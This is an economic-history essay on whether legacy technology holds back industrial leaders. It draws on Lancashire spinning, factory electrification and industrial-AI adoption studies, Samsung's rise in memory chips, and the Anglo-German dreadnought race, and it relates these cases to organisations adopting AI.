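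Counting machines does not distinguish between these cases. In 1913 a Japanese mill with new rings and a Lancashire mill with twenty-year-old mules might both have been using the cheapest method open to them. The Japanese mill gained no advantage by adopting sooner if the Lancashire mill could run its old mules for less than the full cost of new rings. Slow adoption by a leader is therefore not evidence of a burden by itself. To show a burden, one has to compare the leader's costs under both methods, and then ask whether firms acting together could have done better than each did alone. Lancashire firms before 1914 seem to have been able to do slightly better by acting together.

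The United States also complicates the theory that low wages lead followers to adopt a new technology. American mills adopted rings early because the labour that rings replaced was expensive there, which is consistent with Habakkuk's argument. Japan had cheap labour and adopted them anyway, probably because it lacked experienced mule spinners. A latecomer can have good reason to adopt a labour-saving machine if it lacks the kind of labour the machine saves.

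### Lancashire after 1914

Britain's exports of cotton cloth fell by about four-fifths between 1913 and 1939. Sandberg attributes this mainly to changes outside Lancashire's control: many countries built up cotton industries behind tariffs, and production moved to places with cheaper labour, especially Japan. Rings would probably not have saved Lancashire. New England's mills had rings and automatic looms, and spun and wove under one roof, yet they too lost their business to the southern states, where wages were lower.

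Lazonick agrees that the industry had to shrink, but argues that its divided structure kept even the surviving mills from modernising. His argument is stronger for the later period. In 1954, when American mills had no mules left, 59% of British spindles were still mules, and mills scrapped most of them only under a government scheme later that decade. Using mules was reasonable in 1913 but may have become harmful by the 1950s, although mills that expected to close had little reason to buy new machines of any kind.

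Ring spinning may have helped Japan more than its slow adoption hurt Lancashire. Saxonhouse and Wright (2010), in *National Leadership and Competing Technological Paradigms*, found that productivity differed more between countries with the mule, which depended on skill, and British spinners were the best in the world at using it. The ring made that skill less important, and British machinery makers sold ring frames worldwide. But buying them was not enough to succeed. Braguinsky and Hounshell argue that historians have exaggerated how easily the best technology spread among Japan's early mills, and they credit much of the industry's success to competition, which moved spindles and factories to better firms.

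## American factories adopting electric motors and artificial intelligence

American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the benefit came about forty years later. Owners could easily connect a motor to their existing machinery, but they gained much more when they rearranged the whole factory, which was easiest in a new building. Economists often compare this with AI adoption, and Census surveys of American manufacturers now give some evidence on whether established firms are again finding the change harder.

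### From one steam engine to many motors

In most factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), all the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and friction wasted between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

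Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut put motors in its basement beside the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A few went further and gave every machine its own motor, which made shafts unnecessary. Most engineers advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines, because they often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing motors did. A shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group, while a separate motor had to meet its machine's highest demand.

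The direct savings from electric motors were small. Using them to drive groups of machines typically took 20–25% less coal than using steam and shafts, but energy made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production. Even at the top of both ranges, a factory would have cut its total costs by less than 1%.

The larger gains came from removing the shafts, which let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where belts had been in the way, and move one machine without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so this figure may be too high.

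The table sets the spread of electric motors beside productivity in American manufacturing. Both productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

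Between 1909 and 1919, the electric share of factory power roughly doubled, but output per hour grew by only about 1.1% a year. In the following decade, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year, and output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for forty years. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), compared this delay with the slow payoff from computers. He calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

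Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), also discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's argument that large companies with salaried managers were becoming better at coordinating production in those years. This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on electric motors, because rearranging a factory is a job for managers.

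### New buildings and new companies

New factories could take full advantage of electricity from the start. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built one in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts. Some older plants kept using a motor to turn their long shafts for decades, including a shoe factory in Maine that did so until 1962.

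David argued that owners were slow to electrify because they could not justify replacing buildings and shafts that still worked well. Growing industries, such as vehicles and electrical machinery, electrified fastest because they were building new plants anyway. Delay could be a sensible choice for a factory owner, as it could for the Lancashire mill owners who kept their spinning mules.

This is better evidence than Lancashire provides that old equipment slows adoption, but the advantage went to new buildings, not necessarily to new companies. The Baldwin Locomotive Works dated from the 1830s, and its superintendent said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. An established company could also build a new plant and pay for it with income from its old ones. Devine gives examples of old and new plants but does not compare their productivity, so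 it is unclear how far the old ones fell behind. Electrification also did not help a follower country overtake the leader. The United States was already the largest manufacturing nation when electrification began, and it remained so.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar delay in AI adoption. They used a compulsory Census survey they had helped design, which covered about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. Plant managers answered questions about AI in six functions, including quality control and maintenance, and about technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of American plants used some form of AI. The researchers also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, then tracked their growth to 2021.

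These data predate ChatGPT. The AI they cover inspects products or predicts when a machine will fail, and has little in common with an agent that runs experiments. This study and the others discussed below measured AI in production, AI skills and assets across a company, or AI patents. None measured automated research, but they can show how established organisations cope when they adopt AI.

In a productivity J-curve, a firm's productivity falls when it adopts a new technology and later rises above its starting point. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 units a day. The factory takes ten of them off production to prepare data and redesign the work around an AI system, and output drops to 900. If the redesign later allows the 100 workers to make 1,200, productivity has fallen by 10% and then risen to 20% above its original level.

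Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had earlier treated much of the initial fall as a measurement problem. The ten workers are producing something valuable, but statistics do not count a better-organised factory as output. McElheran and colleagues argue that the disruption is also real. They estimate that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, acquire more robots and employ fewer people.

Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, those with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.3% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and other inputs combined. The comparison within firms between 2012 and 2017 showed a productivity loss of about 2%, assuming that hardly any of the firms used AI in 2012.

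A third estimate of the loss is far larger, at 44% of total factor productivity for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. Comparisons between plants can mislead if well-run plants are more likely to use AI, so the researchers looked for a factor that affects AI use without directly affecting productivity. They chose whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers had not named it used slightly more AI, by about a twelfth of a standard deviation, and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI use explains that whole difference, an increase of a full standard deviation would cause a much larger loss.

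The same arithmetic magnifies any error. If those plants were 2% less productive for some unrelated reason, the method would show a false loss of about 20%. The researchers made several checks. In two groups of plants where the barrier had no clear effect on AI use, for example, they found no clear difference in productivity. They also say the 44% applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The losses of 1–2% are a safer guide to the typical adopter.

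The evidence for the later rise is weaker. Between 2017 and 2021, firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had about 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. By 2021, the gains in revenue and productivity would have made up less than a fifth of the losses up to 2017. The estimates also cover only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues think they are probably too favourable. The data are consistent with a J-curve, but they don't show that the average adopter fully recovered its losses.

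### Firm age and lost management practices

The losses fell mainly on older firms. According to the estimates for 2012–2017, one standard deviation more AI use raised productivity by about 3% at a five-year-old firm and lowered it by about 2% at a 25-year-old firm. The effect turned negative at around 13 years. Older firms also gained less afterwards, with extra revenue growth to 2021 of about 1.9% for the five-year-old firm and 0.4% for the 25-year-old firm.

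This supports the idea that legacy makes a new technology harder to adopt. But the comparison needed data from both 2012 and 2017, so it included only firms that already existed in 2012. It can show that a ten-year-old firm did better than a forty-year-old one, but not how a brand-new firm would have done.

Many American factories rely on structured management practices, such as setting clear production targets and reviewing performance with workers on the factory floor. These reviews help managers learn about problems that workers notice first. McElheran and colleagues estimate that, at plants at least 25 years old, one standard deviation more AI use lowered the score for such practices by 0.83 standard deviations. The largest falls were in performance reviews by ordinary workers and in workers' awareness of targets. Using earlier estimates of how these practices affect productivity, the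 researchers attribute about half of the old plants' productivity loss to the decline in these practices.

Here, adopting the new method damages an older way of learning that still worked, whereas in the theory of Brezis and colleagues, old experience is of little use with the new method. A research organisation could do itself similar damage if it stopped holding meetings where staff discuss failed experiments because an AI agent now wrote the summaries.

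But this finding depends on the same method that produced the 44% loss. The survey also compares different plants in 2021 rather than following individual plants as they drop their practices. In the simpler comparison, plants with more structured production management used more AI. Both findings could be true if well-managed plants adopt AI first and then lose some of their management practices, but nobody has yet observed this.

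### Why large firms still adopt more

Many studies find that large firms, which also tend to be old, are the most likely to use AI. But when McElheran and colleagues compared plants of similar size, older ones used slightly less AI, although the difference was statistically clear in only one version of the analysis. Size encourages adoption because a large firm can spread the cost of an AI system over more output, while age appears to make adoption more disruptive.

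*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that size and structured production management both predict AI use. So do cloud computing and predictive software, but not older on-site computers. In the 2025 analysis, spending on such computers made almost no difference, which suggests that old computing equipment neither helped nor hindered adoption much.

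A large firm may also be able to limit its losses. McElheran and colleagues estimate that when some of a firm's plants use AI, labour productivity at its other plants is about 40% higher. That figure also comes from answers about AI expertise, so its size is doubtful, but the idea is plausible because a company with ten plants can try a system in one and copy what works to the others.

AI use is much lower in figures for the whole economy. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) analyses a Census survey of whether firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from about 4% in September 2023 to just over 7% in April 2025. It averaged 16% in the information industry and 1.4% in construction. Most American firms are very small, which pulls the national figure down. A McKinsey survey weighted towards large companies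 found that 78% used AI in at least one function in 2024.

These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) cites newer surveys in which AI use is spreading rapidly but is still concentrated in larger firms. Small latecomers therefore start at a disadvantage, even if they would find it easier to change how they work.

### Do latecomers or late adopters gain more?

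Kopka and Fornahl, in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm Growth* (2023), tested whether latecomer firms use AI to catch up. They combined patent and company data to measure the effect of adding AI to a firm's technical knowledge. Among smaller firms, they found that AI raised productivity for those already at the productivity frontier, the opposite of what leapfrogging would predict. AI also increased innovation, and this effect was greater for large latecomers.

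A large latecomer could therefore produce more inventions with AI without becoming more productive, at least at first. For a question about research, the innovation result may matter more than the productivity result. But a company can use AI heavily in its laboratories without patenting any AI, and its AI patents may cover products unrelated to how it does research.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) studied more than 3,000 Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They scored the "AI readiness" of each company's technical fields from 0 to 1, according to how often patents in those fields also involved AI. They measured each company's AI capability from its annual reports, assets and job advertisements. Companies that advertised for AI staff in 2016 or 2017 counted as early adopters, and all the others as late adopters.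 Only the late adopters clearly gained more productivity from AI capability when their fields had higher readiness.

The estimates imply that late adopters gained only if their readiness was above about 0.75. For them, one extra point on the capability index went with about 8% less revenue per employee in the following year if readiness was 0, and about 3% more if it was 1. The average readiness across all companies was 0.48, where the estimates imply a loss of about 3%.

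The difference between the early and late adopters' results is also uncertain. It is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. And the late group includes any companies that never adopted AI.

Zeng and colleagues advise companies to wait until AI suits their field. A benefit from waiting would differ from a latecomer advantage in early adoption. A company that adopts AI after others do may have led its industry for decades, so leaders could also benefit from waiting.

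### When faster progress makes waiting pay

Tewari, a venture investor, examines when a company should wait to deploy AI, using a real-options model, which treats the chance to invest later as valuable in itself. The company can deploy AI now, run a small pilot, or wait. If it deploys now, it cannot recover the cost, and its system benefits from only part of any later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing immediately but teaches the company how to use AI better. After running a pilot or waiting, the company sees how far AI has advanced before deciding whether to deploy.

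Suppose deployment costs 120 and today's AI would earn the company 100 a year. A pilot costs 30 and makes any later system 20% more valuable to the company. The table shows total profit over two years, depending on what next year's AI could earn. It leaves out interest, uncertainty and anything the company learns from full deployment.

| Next year's AI could earn | Deploy now, keep 20% of progress | Deploy now, keep 80% of progress | Pilot first | Wait |
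|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 160 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 120 | 240 | 210 | 180 |

With the less adaptable system, deploying now is best if next year's AI could earn 200. If it could earn 300, waiting is better than deploying now, and a pilot is better still. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but makes deploying now relatively less attractive. With the more adaptable system, deploying now is best in both cases.

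In the full model, the future is uncertain. If the company learns nothing from full deployment, faster progress favours waiting over deploying whenever the probability that later deployment will be profitable exceeds the share of progress that carries over to an installed system. Learning from deployment makes this condition harder to meet. Greater uncertainty, with the same average progress, also makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can choose not to deploy if AI disappoints.

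The mills that attached a large motor to their old shafts had something like the model's less adaptable system. They saved some energy but would still have had to rebuild to get most of the later gains. A latecomer that had bought nothing could install separate motors from the start. But the model doesn't include competitors, so a company loses no customers while it waits. It also assumes that the company can buy better AI later, which may not be true if leading developers keep their best AI to themselves.

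In software research, a company can often replace one AI model with a better one and keep the rest of its system, so it has little reason to wait. A robotic laboratory is more like a factory, because its instruments, layout and software have to fit together. A latecomer building such a laboratory might benefit from letting others build first, though a leader that ran a small pilot in the meantime could benefit just as much.

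## Korean electronics firms overtaking Japan

In the late 1980s, Japanese companies sold more than 70% of the world's DRAMs, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. By 1992 the largest producer was Samsung, a Korean company that had released its first DRAM only eight years earlier. The electrification of American factories did not change which country led, but in DRAMs a latecomer clearly overtook the leaders. It is less clear how much of Samsung's success came from having no older technology, and how much from money, foreign knowledge and government support.

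### Windows of opportunity

Perez and Soete's *Catching up in technology* (1988) argues that latecomers have their best chance when one technology gives way to another, a moment it calls a window of opportunity. A newcomer to a mature technology has to match its rivals' large plants and long experience. When a technology is new, nobody has much experience, so entry costs less, although the newcomer still needs people who understand the science.

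Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, distinguished three routes for latecomers. In path-following, latecomers develop the same technology in the same order as the leader, but at lower cost. In stage-skipping, they skip some steps and save time. In path-creating, they use a new technology to go in a direction the leader has not taken. Existing equipment and experience should hold leaders back most when a latecomer creates a new path, because those assets are then most likely to lose value.

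Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, add that changes in demand (including recessions) or government policy can open a window of opportunity. They stress that such a window helps only latecomers that have already built the skills to use it, much as Cohen and Levinthal argued about absorptive capacity.

### How Samsung passed the Japanese memory makers

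A new generation of DRAM appeared every three or four years, usually storing four times as much as the last: 1K, 4K, 16K, 64K. Japanese companies had themselves overtaken American ones around 1980. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how they had kept catching up with one generation just as the Americans launched the next. In the late 1970s, they began developing two generations at once and concentrated on better production methods. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips in 1980, the best American supplier's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese supplier's.

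Samsung followed the same strategy. In 1983 it committed to making DRAMs, licensed a 64K chip design from the American company Micron, and recruited Korean engineers who had worked in the American industry. Korea's first commercial 64K chip came out in 1984, about five years after American and Japanese companies had developed theirs. By the 16M generation, Samsung had almost caught up. Toshiba had a sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung, but Samsung was the first to mass-produce the chip, in 1991. It was the largest producer of DRAMs in 1992 and of all memory chips in 1993. Korea passed Japan in memory chips in 1999.

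Lee and Lim classed this as stage-skipping because Korean companies started with the 64K chip and never made the earlier ones. Shin objects that any company entering then would have left out obsolete products. When Samsung overtook its rivals, it skipped no stages and developed the 4M and 16M chips at almost the same time. Shin's description seems more accurate. Starting late spared Samsung the cost of the early generations, but Samsung also missed the income and experience that Japanese companies had gained from them.

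Shin measures leadership by market share, which can differ from leadership in research. Toshiba was often the first to develop new generations of NAND flash, a kind of memory that keeps its contents without power. Samsung brought them to market sooner and became the largest producer in 2002, although Toshiba still seemed about as good at development. The Korean case is therefore strong evidence that a latecomer can overtake in manufacturing, but weaker evidence that it can do so in research.

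### Larger wafers and stacked cells

Chipmakers produce many chips at once on a round silicon wafer. In the late 1980s they had to decide when to move from 6-inch wafers to 8-inch ones, which hold more chips but need a factory that costs more, and at first a larger share of the chips may be faulty. Samsung moved when only IBM had done so. The industry was in recession, and equipment makers gave Samsung large discounts for trying their new machines.

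The table uses Samsung's figures for this move and its later move to 12-inch wafers, expressed as multiples of those for the smaller wafer. The last column gives the share of chips that must work in the new factory to match the old factory's investment per working chip, assuming 80% of the old factory's chips work.

| Change of wafer | Investment per wafer | Output per wafer | Investment per unit of output | Break-even share of working chips |
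|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 inches, market price | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.78 | 62% |
| 6 to 8 inches, Samsung's price | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 53% |
| 8 to 12 inches, market price | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.74 | 59% |
| 8 to 12 inches, Samsung's price | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.57 | 45% |

A Japanese company paying the market price needed 62% of its chips to work, and might reasonably have doubted that they would. But it could probably have obtained a similar discount by ordering early. Old equipment was not much of an obstacle either. Memory makers have to replace their equipment with every generation, so Shin sees far less room for a latecomer advantage in memory than in steel, where new methods are rare and old plants last. AI developers also replace their models and chips quickly, so old ones should be only a small burden for them.

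Companies also had to choose how to fit more storage cells onto a chip once the flat surface was full. They could dig trenches into the silicon or stack the cells above it. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches. Samsung and Hitachi chose stacks, Samsung because its managers thought trenched chips would be hard to shrink. Toshiba and NEC then had trouble with faulty chips and had to switch to stacking, which delayed their 4M chips. Hitachi briefly took the lead before Samsung passed it.

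Hitachi was also an established Japanese producer, so an established position can hardly explain which firms chose correctly. Shin's account of the choice also relies on interviews with Samsung officials in 2004, long after the gamble had succeeded.

Success may have held Japanese firms back in a different way. They expected DRAMs to become a commodity with thin profit margins and began investing heavily in custom chips. Samsung had already spent a great deal on DRAMs and had no comparable alternative, so it had more reason to take risks to cut its costs.

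### Money, foreign knowledge and the state

Samsung probably benefited more from finance than from having no legacy systems. Between 1987 and 1992, its chip division spent about 40% of revenue on plant and equipment, roughly twice the industry average. From 1988 to 1991, it invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAMs, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the heaviest Japanese investor.

Samsung's memory business lost money for its first seven years, and other companies in the group helped keep it going. The group was already about as large as its rivals, with sales of $21.1 billion in 1987 compared with $20.2 billion for Toshiba and $23.6 billion for Hitachi. It had also learned mass production by making consumer electronics. Samsung was a latecomer to memory chips, but it had the kinds of existing resources and experience that help a company enter a new field. An AI start-up without a rich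 parent company is in a much weaker position.

Investing during a recession also helped POSCO, the Korean steelmaker that overtook Nippon Steel in the late 1990s. Lee and Malerba report that POSCO bought modern equipment for its second mill cheaply after the second oil shock, when established producers were more willing to sell their technology.

The Korean state initially did less to support memory chips than one might expect. A public research institute advised in a confidential report that a chip industry required a population of over 100 million, an income per head above $10,000, and enough domestic demand to absorb more than half of production. In East Asia, only Japan qualified. The government introduced support programmes later.

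A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan unintentionally helped Korean firms by effectively setting a minimum price for DRAMs. The price of 256K chips, which would normally have kept falling, rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese producers made an estimated $3–4 billion in extra profit, and Korean companies got time to recover their investments.

Korea still depended heavily on other countries. In 1989 it imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and 90% of the raw materials, and exported about 90% of the semiconductors it made. It had almost ignored equipment to concentrate on DRAMs, whereas Japan had developed both together. Shin cites Gerschenkron's observation that nineteenth-century latecomers were slow to master machine tools, which required very special skills. Samsung could overtake Japanese firms without mastering chipmaking equipment because it could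 buy the equipment from foreign suppliers. Export controls now block such sales to some Chinese companies.

Hyundai and LG, two other Korean groups with little legacy, also entered late and chose stacked cells, but they did worse. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and a difficult merger, their combined memory business struggled until the early 2000s. Shin attributes much of its recovery to a senior Samsung engineer who joined in 2001 and introduced Samsung's production methods. The evidence includes an interview with that engineer, who may have overrated his own contribution, but the example suggests that production knowledge mattered more than having little legacy.

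Latecomers also had less success with chips that are harder to design. American companies kept their lead in microprocessors and custom chip design. Shin counts only two changes of leadership in the semiconductor industry in more than fifty years, both in memory. AI research requires heavy investment, as memory chips do, but it also depends on design skill, so overtaking the leaders may be harder in AI than it was in memory.

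### Digital television and mobile phones

Old technology more plausibly held Japanese firms back in television. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, and Japanese manufacturers had developed an analogue system for high-definition television, but the United States adopted a digital standard in 1996. *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee, Lim and Song, 2005) examines how Korean companies used the switch to digital to catch up.

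Korean companies and public bodies formed a research consortium that followed the negotiations over digital television standards in advanced countries. This enabled it to develop a television compatible with the standard those countries finally agreed on. The original technology still came from abroad. LG bought control of Zenith, an American manufacturer with important patents on the digital standard.

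Samsung became the largest seller of televisions in 2006, but by then flat panels were replacing picture tubes. Korean companies had invested heavily in panels, as they had in memory chips, so the digital standard explains only part of their success.

In mobile phones, Korea adopted CDMA, a digital system in which many calls share the same frequencies and each has its own code. Samsung worked with the American company Qualcomm to commercialize it, and Korean manufacturers paid Qualcomm royalties. A latecomer that adopts a new technology risks choosing a standard that fails or finding no customers. The Korean government reduced the second risk by making CDMA the national standard. Japan had developed its own digital standard, which hardly anyone used abroad.

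The leaders in phones, however, were Motorola and then Nokia. CDMA had given Samsung a way to enter the market and catch up, but it passed Nokia only in 2012, after another change of technology, with smartphones that ran Google's Android software.

### Did the four conditions hold?

The table applies the four conditions that Brezis and colleagues set for overtaking.

| Condition | Memory chips | Digital television and CDMA |
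|---|---|---|
| Large wage gap | Held, but capital mattered more than labour | Held, with little sign that it was decisive |
| New method first looks worse to the experienced | Partly: larger wafers risked more faulty chips | Probably: the older systems already worked |
| Old experience is of little use | Did not hold: each generation built on the last | Partly: digital circuits were new, but mass production was not |
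| Much greater eventual productivity | Held | Held |

In 1995 Korea's output per head was just over a third of Japan's, so wages probably differed a good deal. But the third condition did not hold in memory chips, where Korea's success is clearest. A latecomer can therefore overtake the leaders in a way the model does not describe, by outspending them and learning to manufacture better than they do.

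### Why some leaders respond in time

Lee and Malerba use the term "incumbent trap" for a leader's tendency to stay with the technology it knows. They acknowledge that this can be rational at the time, as it seems to have been for many Lancashire mills. Across six industries they count eleven changes of leadership and only two periods in which the leader kept its position. Since they were studying changes of leadership, this ratio is weak evidence of how often leaders respond in time.

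Their account of cameras suggests that leaders do better when a new technology builds on what they know. In the mid-1960s, Japanese companies overtook German ones with the single-lens reflex camera, in which the photographer looks through the same lens that takes the picture. German companies had invented it but were slow to adopt it. When digital sensors replaced film, Canon and Nikon kept their lead. Much of the camera stayed the same, and Japanese companies already had experience with the digital parts.

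Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, simulated such changes. In the simulations, whether the leader survived depended on how disruptive the new technology was, how strongly the leader was tied to the old one, and how capable the leader was at the start. The researchers designed the model to reproduce the history of mobile phones and memory chips, so it shows that these factors could explain what happened but doesn't prove that they did.

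Samsung avoided the trap after it became the leader. It began testing 12-inch wafers in 1997, two to four years before its competitors, and again obtained large discounts. Its designers and production engineers developed new chips together on the same site. They also used techniques developed for future generations of chips to improve current products. Between 1991 and 1995, Samsung shrank its 16M chip from 127 to 60 square millimetres, so many more fit on each wafer. AI companies do something similar in reverse when they use their current models to help develop the next ones.

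Memory chips also became harder to copy. They had to meet about 10 technical standards in the early 1990s, but one type designed later that decade had to meet about 330. The leader could help set these standards and prepare for them before its rivals. When Samsung's DRAM production lines fell behind the latest technology, it used them to make flash memory and enter a new market.

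## HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race

HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship completed in December 1906, outclassed every other battleship afloat, and navies soon called all ships of its kind dreadnoughts. Britain had far more of the older battleships than any other country, so it had the most to lose from making them obsolete. By introducing the new technology itself, the leading naval power risked helping Germany, a latecomer that had begun to build a large battle fleet only in 1898.

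### What the ship changed

Older battleships typically carried four 12-inch guns and a larger number of smaller ones. The Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to either side. Gunners were learning to hit targets at 6,000 yards or more, a range at which smaller guns were less effective. They corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and they could easily confuse the splashes from guns of different sizes. A ship whose main guns were all the same size avoided this problem.

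The Dreadnought was also the first battleship with steam turbines. It could reach 21 knots, about three knots faster than most older battleships, so its captain could usually stay at the range where its big guns had the greatest advantage. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, an annual reference book, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships.

If one dreadnought was worth three older battleships, Britain had much to lose. Germany could cancel out a British lead of 20 older battleships, for example, by building seven more dreadnoughts than Britain did.

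### The complaint about a level start

Critics complained that by building *Dreadnought*, Britain had thrown away an overwhelming lead and given Germany a level start (Arthur Marder, *Admiral Sir John Fisher*, U.S. Naval Institute, 1942). Some later historians partly agree. Sandhaus, for example, writes that the new type eliminated Britain's existing advantage. Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, never denied that the competition in battleships would have to start again. Marder defends him by arguing that such ships were coming anyway, so it was better for Britain to be first.

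There is good evidence that other navies were already moving toward all-big-gun battleships. Japan laid down the Satsuma five months before Britain laid down the Dreadnought. Japan planned to give the ship twelve 12-inch guns but installed only four because it didn't have enough of them. American designers had started work on a similar ship in 1904.

Brooks's *Dreadnought* (2007) points out that Britain had usually let other navies innovate and then responded. Angus Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* recounts the argument that Britain could have kept improving its older type of battleship and relied on its shipyards to overtake any rival that moved first. This would have delayed the race, which suited Britain because it had the bigger fleet.

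The plan depended on British yards being faster than foreign ones. Britain finished the Dreadnought 14 months after laying it down, whereas the first American equivalents took from December 1906 to early 1910, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. But the British had saved time by using guns and turrets made for other ships, which they could hardly do for a whole fleet. Marder also thought that German yards were by then about as fast as British ones. If so, waiting would have been riskier than Brooks suggests.

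### The race from 1905 to 1914

Germany committed itself to a large fleet in naval laws of 1898 and 1900, before the Dreadnought existed. With later additions, these laws provided for 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers by 1920, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1910). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, had decided by the autumn of 1905 to match the new British ships. A 1906 law raised spending to pay for the German ships, and a 1908 law increased the building rate from three large ships a year to four.

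The table shows how many battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind each country included in its yearly building programme, as listed in Kelley Ross's *Dreadnought* (2004). Battlecruisers had similarly big guns but gave up armour for speed.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Britain had slowed its shipbuilding just as Germany sped up. In March 1909 the British government warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 instead of the expected 13, as The Spectator (1909) reported. Part of the alarm arose because a shipyard in Danzig had asked for a contract early to avoid laying off workers, and the British naval attaché in Berlin mistakenly reported this as an extra battleship. Britain decided to build eight ships under its 1909 programme, twice as many as Germany.

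When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. Counts for Germany range from 17 to 22, or 59% to 76% of the British number.

Germany found the race hard to afford. A speaker in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1908-9* (1908) put German naval spending at £14 million in 1907, rising to £23 million in 1911. Germany's national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, partly because the country was also paying for Europe's largest army.

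The new ships also forced Germany to enlarge its docks and widen the Kiel Canal, which let its fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea without going round Denmark. The canal had opened in 1895, and widening it took from 1907 to 1914. Marder found no evidence for the belief that Fisher had planned this expense. The canal burdened Germany much as the railway tracks in Veblen's example burdened Britain, but Germany was the latecomer.

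### Why Germany did not take the lead

A fresh start helps a latecomer most if the leader hesitates, but Britain did not hesitate to build the new type of ship. In the model of Brezis and colleagues, the leader also switches to a new method if it is clearly better from the first day, as Fisher's ship was. Germany's first dreadnought, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, nearly three years after HMS Dreadnought.

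Most of Britain's existing strengths were still useful, since its shipyards, gun makers and experienced crews could also build and operate dreadnoughts. Britain was also willing to discard ships that no longer helped. In 1905 Fisher struck 154 outdated vessels off the active list, many of them small ships on distant stations, and used their crews to keep better reserve ships ready for war. The older battleships kept some value. In 1909 the minister responsible for the navy said dreadnoughts had shortened the lives of two classes without making them obsolete, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

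Britain could also concentrate its money on the navy, while Germany had land borders to defend. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army.

Germany still gained from the switch to dreadnoughts. Horowitz (2010) concludes in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that dreadnoughts helped newer naval powers gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because they had no old fleet to rebuild or abandon. Germany adopted the dreadnought later than Britain and narrowed the gap, but never overtook it. This may have been close to what Tirpitz wanted, since he aimed for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Historians disagree about his purpose, but many of those cited in *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) think he mainly wanted to deter Britain and bargain with it.

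### Horowitz's theory of military adoption

Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. High costs favour rich countries, which are often the established powers. Newer forces have an advantage when an innovation requires heavy reorganisation, because they have fewer habits and careers tied to the old way of fighting. Reorganising is hardest when the innovation changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its senior officers.

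Dreadnoughts were expensive but required fairly little reorganisation, because admirals still commanded lines of battleships. Fisher had wanted a more disruptive change. Angus Ross describes Fisher's plan to defend British waters with submarines and torpedo craft, and to protect the empire and its trade with squadrons of fast battlecruisers. Battleships would eventually have lost their central role. The Royal Navy embraced the new battleship much more readily than the rest of the plan.

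Cost also mattered most for nuclear weapons, which required enormous spending but little reorganisation. Horowitz finds that they widened the gap between the major powers and other states. As knowledge spread and the cost fell, more countries could acquire them.

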